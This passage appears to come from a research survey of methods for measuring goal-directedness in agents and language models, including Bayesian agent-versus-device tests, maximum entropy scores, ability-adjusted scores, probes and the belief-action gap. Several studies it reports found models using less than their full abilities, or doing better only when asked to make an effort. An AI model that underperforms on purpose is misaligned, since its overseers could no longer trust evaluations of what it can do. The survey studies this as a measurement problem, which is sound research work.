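Giving an agent several different results at the same point would show whether it uses feedback there, but not how goal-directed it is in general. Several research groups have tried to measure this numerically. Most of their methods build on an idea from Daniel Dennett, the philosopher who wrote about the digger wasp. He argued that it makes sense to describe a system as having a goal when doing so helps predict its behaviour.

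### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. Like Langosco and colleagues' test for goal misgeneralisation, it compares two explanations of a system's behaviour, as an "agent" that pursues a goal or as a "device" that follows a rule from inputs to outputs. If the two explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) ÷ (P(path | agent) + P(path | device)).

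Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. They defined an agent as something that heads for one of the balloons but makes mistakes at an unknown rate. A device, in their definition, chooses each move from its previous move and whatever is directly in front of it.

Suppose the triangle takes ten steps in a straight line towards the red balloon, and each step is the only best move. If its goal is the red balloon and its error rate is *ε*, the path has probability (1 − *ε*)¹⁰. Averaged over all error rates from 0 to 1, this is 1/11. The red balloon is one of four possible goals, and the other three add almost nothing, so

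P(path | agent) ≈ 1/4 × 1/11 ≈ 0.023.

A device would have been in the same situation ten times, with an empty square ahead, and made the same move each time. Averaging over every way of dividing the probability among the four moves gives

P(path | device) = 6/(11 × 12 × 13) ≈ 0.0035.

The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore 0.023/(0.023 + 0.0035), or about 87 percent. A route with bends would be stronger evidence for an agent, because each bend puts the triangle in a new situation where a device might have done anything.

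The table shows the odds for some of the paths in the experiment.

| Path | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Along the walls | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| At random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

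On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, then changed course for a different one. The device explanation won easily until the researchers' calculation allowed agents to switch goals, and then the agent explanation did. A flexible agent can therefore look like a device if the calculation assumes that its goal never changes.

The result also depends on which devices the researchers include. None of theirs can play out a preset sequence of moves, so a timed script that followed a winding route to a balloon would count as an agent. An agent in this sense also doesn't have to plan. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network that picks moves for the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well even without searching ahead. "It wants to win" is a far shorter description of the network than a list of its weights.

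### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a score for how well a particular goal predicts behaviour, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They start with a model of something that pursues the goal more or less reliably:

*P*(action) = exp(*β* × value of the action) ÷ Σ exp(*β* × value of each action).

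An action's value is how well it is expected to serve the goal. When *β* is 0, actions in the model are random, and as *β* grows, the best action becomes more likely. This rule gives the most random behaviour possible for any given level of success, so using it requires no assumptions about the agent beyond its goal and how well it does.

The score compares the model's predictions with random guessing. For one decision among *n* actions,

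MEG = the largest average of [log *P*(action) − log(1/*n*)] over all values of *β*,

where the average is over the actions the agent actually takes. With several decisions, the terms for each decision are added together.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. The best model also does so 80 percent of the time, so

MEG = 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

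A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69, which is the maximum for one choice between two actions. The maximum rises with the number of decisions, so scores from tasks of different lengths are not directly comparable.

A score of zero means the proposed goal predicts the behaviour no better than guessing. A mouse that moves at random scores zero, and so does any mouse whose movements cannot affect whether it gets the cheese. But a mouse that scores zero for cheese may be pursuing a different goal.

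A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 too, because a negative *β* predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues point out that anyone who wants to avoid this can make the score negative for agents that do worse than random.

### Choosing the candidate goal

A fixed routine can get a perfect score under the same formula. Suppose one mouse always goes left, whatever it sees, and another always goes to a drop of water, wherever the water is.

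| Mouse | Position of the cheese | MEG for cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | Always on the left | 0.69 |
| Always goes left | On the left 90 percent of the time | 0.37 |
| Always goes left | Left or right at random | 0 |
| Always goes to the water | Left or right at random, regardless of the water | 0 |
| Always goes to the water | Always on the opposite side from the water | 0.69 |

The first mouse behaves the same way in all three of its rows. Its high scores come from a narrow environment in which going left happens to lead to cheese. The second mouse responds perfectly to the position of the water, but it scores zero when the researcher wrongly tests for cheese as its goal and the cheese's position is unrelated to the water's.

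One remedy is to test many goals and keep the highest score, and MacDermott and colleagues give an algorithm for this. But a long enough list of goals would include "be on the left", which gives the first mouse a perfect score wherever the cheese is. Similarly, any program that always gives the same output for the same input can get the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly those outputs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against scoring a language model on the text it writes, and suggest choosing goals that concern the effects of the agent's actions.

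*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) states the underlying problem formally. After someone has watched an agent, their remaining uncertainty about its goal has two parts:

uncertainty about the goal = uncertainty among goals that produce the same behaviour + uncertainty about which behaviour it is.

As with the three controllers in the corridor, more watching can reduce only the second part.

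Asking a language model what it prefers may be an easier way to find a candidate goal. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether such preferences affect how well models perform. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and used the answers to rank the outcomes. The rankings predicted 94 percent of the models' other choices.

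The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, described in the prompt, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Blind AI judges preferred entries written for a highly ranked outcome over those written for a low-ranked one 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better, because the judges preferred their entries 76.8 percent of the time when the prompt included a plea to make an effort.

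The models wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful, so the promised outcome had some effect, although they may not have treated the imaginary sponsor as real. A ranking that predicts a model's choices very well may therefore be a poor guide to what it works towards in another task.

### Separating ability from effort

MEG also does not separate goals from abilities. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19 whether it has a poor sense of smell or little interest in cheese.

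Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by first measuring what a model can do. Their score is

GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

All three results are averages. A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and a score of 0 means it did no better than choosing at random.

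In one task, a model gets three, four or five blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and the model can measure each one as often as it likes. Each measurement has a typical error of 10 percent of the block's height, so averaging several gives a better estimate.

The researchers tested how well a model can measure by having it find the height of a single block in a separate task and recording its errors. They then ran a simulation that added errors of that size to the block heights in the tower task and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. They used the height of the resulting tower to estimate what the model could achieve.

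With four blocks to choose from, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimetres. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16.8 centimetres, but its towers average only 16.2. Its score is (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or 0.67. If another model also averages 16.2 but measures too badly to do better, even when measuring is its only task, it scores 1. Only the first model fell short of its ability, which Everitt and colleagues call unwillingness.

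Another task gave the models the blocks' heights and asked them to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In a third, the models also had to build the towers while the software occasionally changed their actions or inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. The last task also required measuring the blocks. For each task, the researchers separately tested the skills involved, such as listing possible arrangements or building a given tower.

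The eight models tested came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and their developers have since replaced them all. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro. The top two seemed to use slightly less than their full abilities when they had to measure the blocks, although the margins of error were too wide to be sure. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given tower but no better than the other models when building was part of a larger task, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks.

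Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, noted that it should probably measure them again, and then built its towers without doing so.

The longer text of the larger task might have made the models measure less accurately. To test this, the researchers had the Gemini models measure every block and then build, one step at a time, in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when given the whole task at once, so the length of the text was not the main cause. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but its towers still fell far short of what the simulation predicted it could achieve.

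This is good evidence that the models had abilities they did not fully use. But the score assumes that a model does its best on the small tasks. If it doesn't, the researchers will underestimate its ability and its score will be too high. Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that models do not always do their best without encouragement. Knowing when to use a skill is also an ability, so a low score could partly reflect poor organisation. However, the researchers found that the models nearly always had the right general approach.

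The score also applies only to the goal in the prompt. Training may have taught a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and such a model might stop measuring early to balance accuracy against length. Like the mouse that goes to the water, it would get a low score even though it was pursuing a goal, because that goal is not the one being scored.

### Persistence can be a loop

Everitt and colleagues also counted how many measurements a model took when measuring was its only task. Psychologists use similar tests of persistence to measure people's motivation. But language models sometimes got stuck in a loop and kept measuring the same block, which would score as strong motivation on this test. They reported medians to limit the effect of these loops and acknowledged that the count does not distinguish habitual from deliberate behaviour.

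Sticking to a goal is ambiguous in the same way. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes a task in which people and models could abandon their current goal for a better one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs and never more than once per run, which was too rarely for the researchers to calculate how well it chose a new goal. Strong commitment and failure to respond to better goals could both produce this result.

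### Reading the model's map

An agent can also fail because it is wrong about where it is or where its goal is. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with probes to look for such mistakes. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, text maps of 300 grids, some open and some mazes, between 7 and 15 squares wide. The model saw the whole map and chose one step at a time towards a goal square.

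The agent's share of optimal moves fell from 97 percent on the smallest grids to 79 percent on the largest, and from 100 percent on open grids to 67 percent in the most complex mazes. The researchers then altered the grids without changing their difficulty, by reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, exchanging rows and columns, or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference.

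This result is evidence against a preference for particular directions or layouts, because a memorised sequence of moves would fail on a reflected grid. It does not rule out every cue-response rule. An agent following the rule "step towards the goal square" would do equally well after all four changes, although it would often get stuck in a maze.

Adding a key to the map had more effect. When the model needed the key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of attempts, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and the useless key lay on one of them, the model collected the key 67 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

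They then trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations. A small neural network identified about 70 percent of the squares correctly. On 11-by-11 grids it identified 76 percent, compared with 39 percent for a linear probe. The decoded maps were blurred but usually placed the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions. After the model had written out its reasoning, the map was harder to decode, but accuracy in decoding the next move rose from 42 to 66 percent.

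Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 percent would have been right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures came from a mistaken picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible but hard to judge, because a wrong move can also fit an imprecise map by luck. Across all moves, 87 percent fitted the real grid and 83 percent fitted the decoded map, so the probes did not capture everything the model used.

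The researchers also replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in one layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while replacing them in all layers at once always did. As with some of the Sokoban probes, finding information in a layer did not mean that editing that layer would change the agent's behaviour.

### The belief-action gap

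Several of the same researchers developed a newer score. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, define the gap as

gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the action taken,

where the agent's own estimated beliefs determine both expected values. Suppose an agent believes there is a 60 percent chance that the goal is on its right and a 40 percent chance that it is on its left, and reaching the goal is worth 1. Going right has an expected value of 0.6 and going left has an expected value of 0.4, so an agent that goes left has a gap of 0.2. If it knew where the goal was, it could expect to get 1, so not knowing costs it another 0.4. The gap is a failure to act on its beliefs, and the other 0.4 is the cost of uncertainty.

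Okcu and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on 3,194 decisions in a grid with a key and a locked door. They estimated its beliefs with probes and inferred from its actions how much it valued each position. The average gap was 0.47 when the model had to answer without reasoning and 0.27 after it reasoned, so reasoning seemed to help it act on its information. But the probes found less precise information about its position after reasoning, and the average cost of uncertainty rose from 0.21 to 0.31. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction and then chose that direction.

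The inferred values are the weakest part of this method. In new positions, they predicted 29 percent of the model's actions before reasoning and 45 percent afterwards. Guessing among four directions would predict 25 percent. Some of the improvement in the gap may therefore come from a better estimate of the values. Inferring values from actions can also hide a routine, because an agent that always goes left will seem to value positions on the left. Values from an independent source would avoid this problem.

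A much simpler measure is how often a model mentions its goal. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) studied models playing the board game Risk. Gemini mentioned the winning condition in 58.5 percent of its plans, Claude in 3.1 percent and GPT-5.1 in 0.4 percent. Models gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when they mentioned the condition and 4.1 on other turns. But Gemini mentioned it more often when it already held many territories, so being ahead might explain both the mentions and the larger gains. A model can also pursue a goal without mentioning it.

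### Are goals in the eye of the beholder?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such score can be objective. Some of its objections concern extreme cases. For example, if there is no cheese, every strategy for getting it is equally good, so a mouse wandering at random would count as pursuing cheese perfectly.

MEG handles an environment without cheese reasonably well, because every mouse scores zero when its actions cannot affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this but point out that zero is then also the highest possible score. Measuring ability first, as Everitt and colleagues do, makes the problem worse, although Rajcic and Søgaard suggest it could help. The best possible result equals the random one, so the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0. An environment without cheese therefore provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese.

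A harder objection is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. Experimenters can separate some of these goals by offering a different cheese or feeding the mouse first, as in devaluation tests on rats, but they can never test every possibility. The possible goals also don't always compete. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the distant one. So if a mouse can reduce its hunger only by getting cheese, it will score at least as high for getting cheese as for reducing hunger.

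Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become too large. A researcher can keep them manageable by treating the second mouse's behaviour as a fixed part of the environment, but the score may not apply to a different opponent.

Looking for goals inside the agent raises other problems. Different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways, and a mouse might find cheese by searching for something yellow, without representing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and the researchers conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

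That conclusion is too strong. The classifiers were meant to detect a weight pattern shared by many networks, whereas the Sokoban researchers studied the activations of one network and could redirect that network by editing them. A classifier may have failed because the evidence lies elsewhere. An experimenter can address the problem of the yellow-seeking mouse by separating the colour from the cheese, much as Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun.

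The broader claim that a score describes how well a system fits a chosen model is correct, and Orseau and colleagues already called their definition relative. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that such measures answer the objection by making the interpretation explicit, since readers can see which goals the researchers considered. Two researchers who disagree about the right goal can then calculate both scores and test which goal still predicts the behaviour when the environment changes.

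Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the scores can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the scores in suitable settings. They would prefer to watch agents interact in realistic simulations and look for features such as persistence, without first specifying a goal. But an agent may also persist because it is stuck in a loop, so researchers would still have to change the simulated circumstances and decide which changes ought to matter to the agent.
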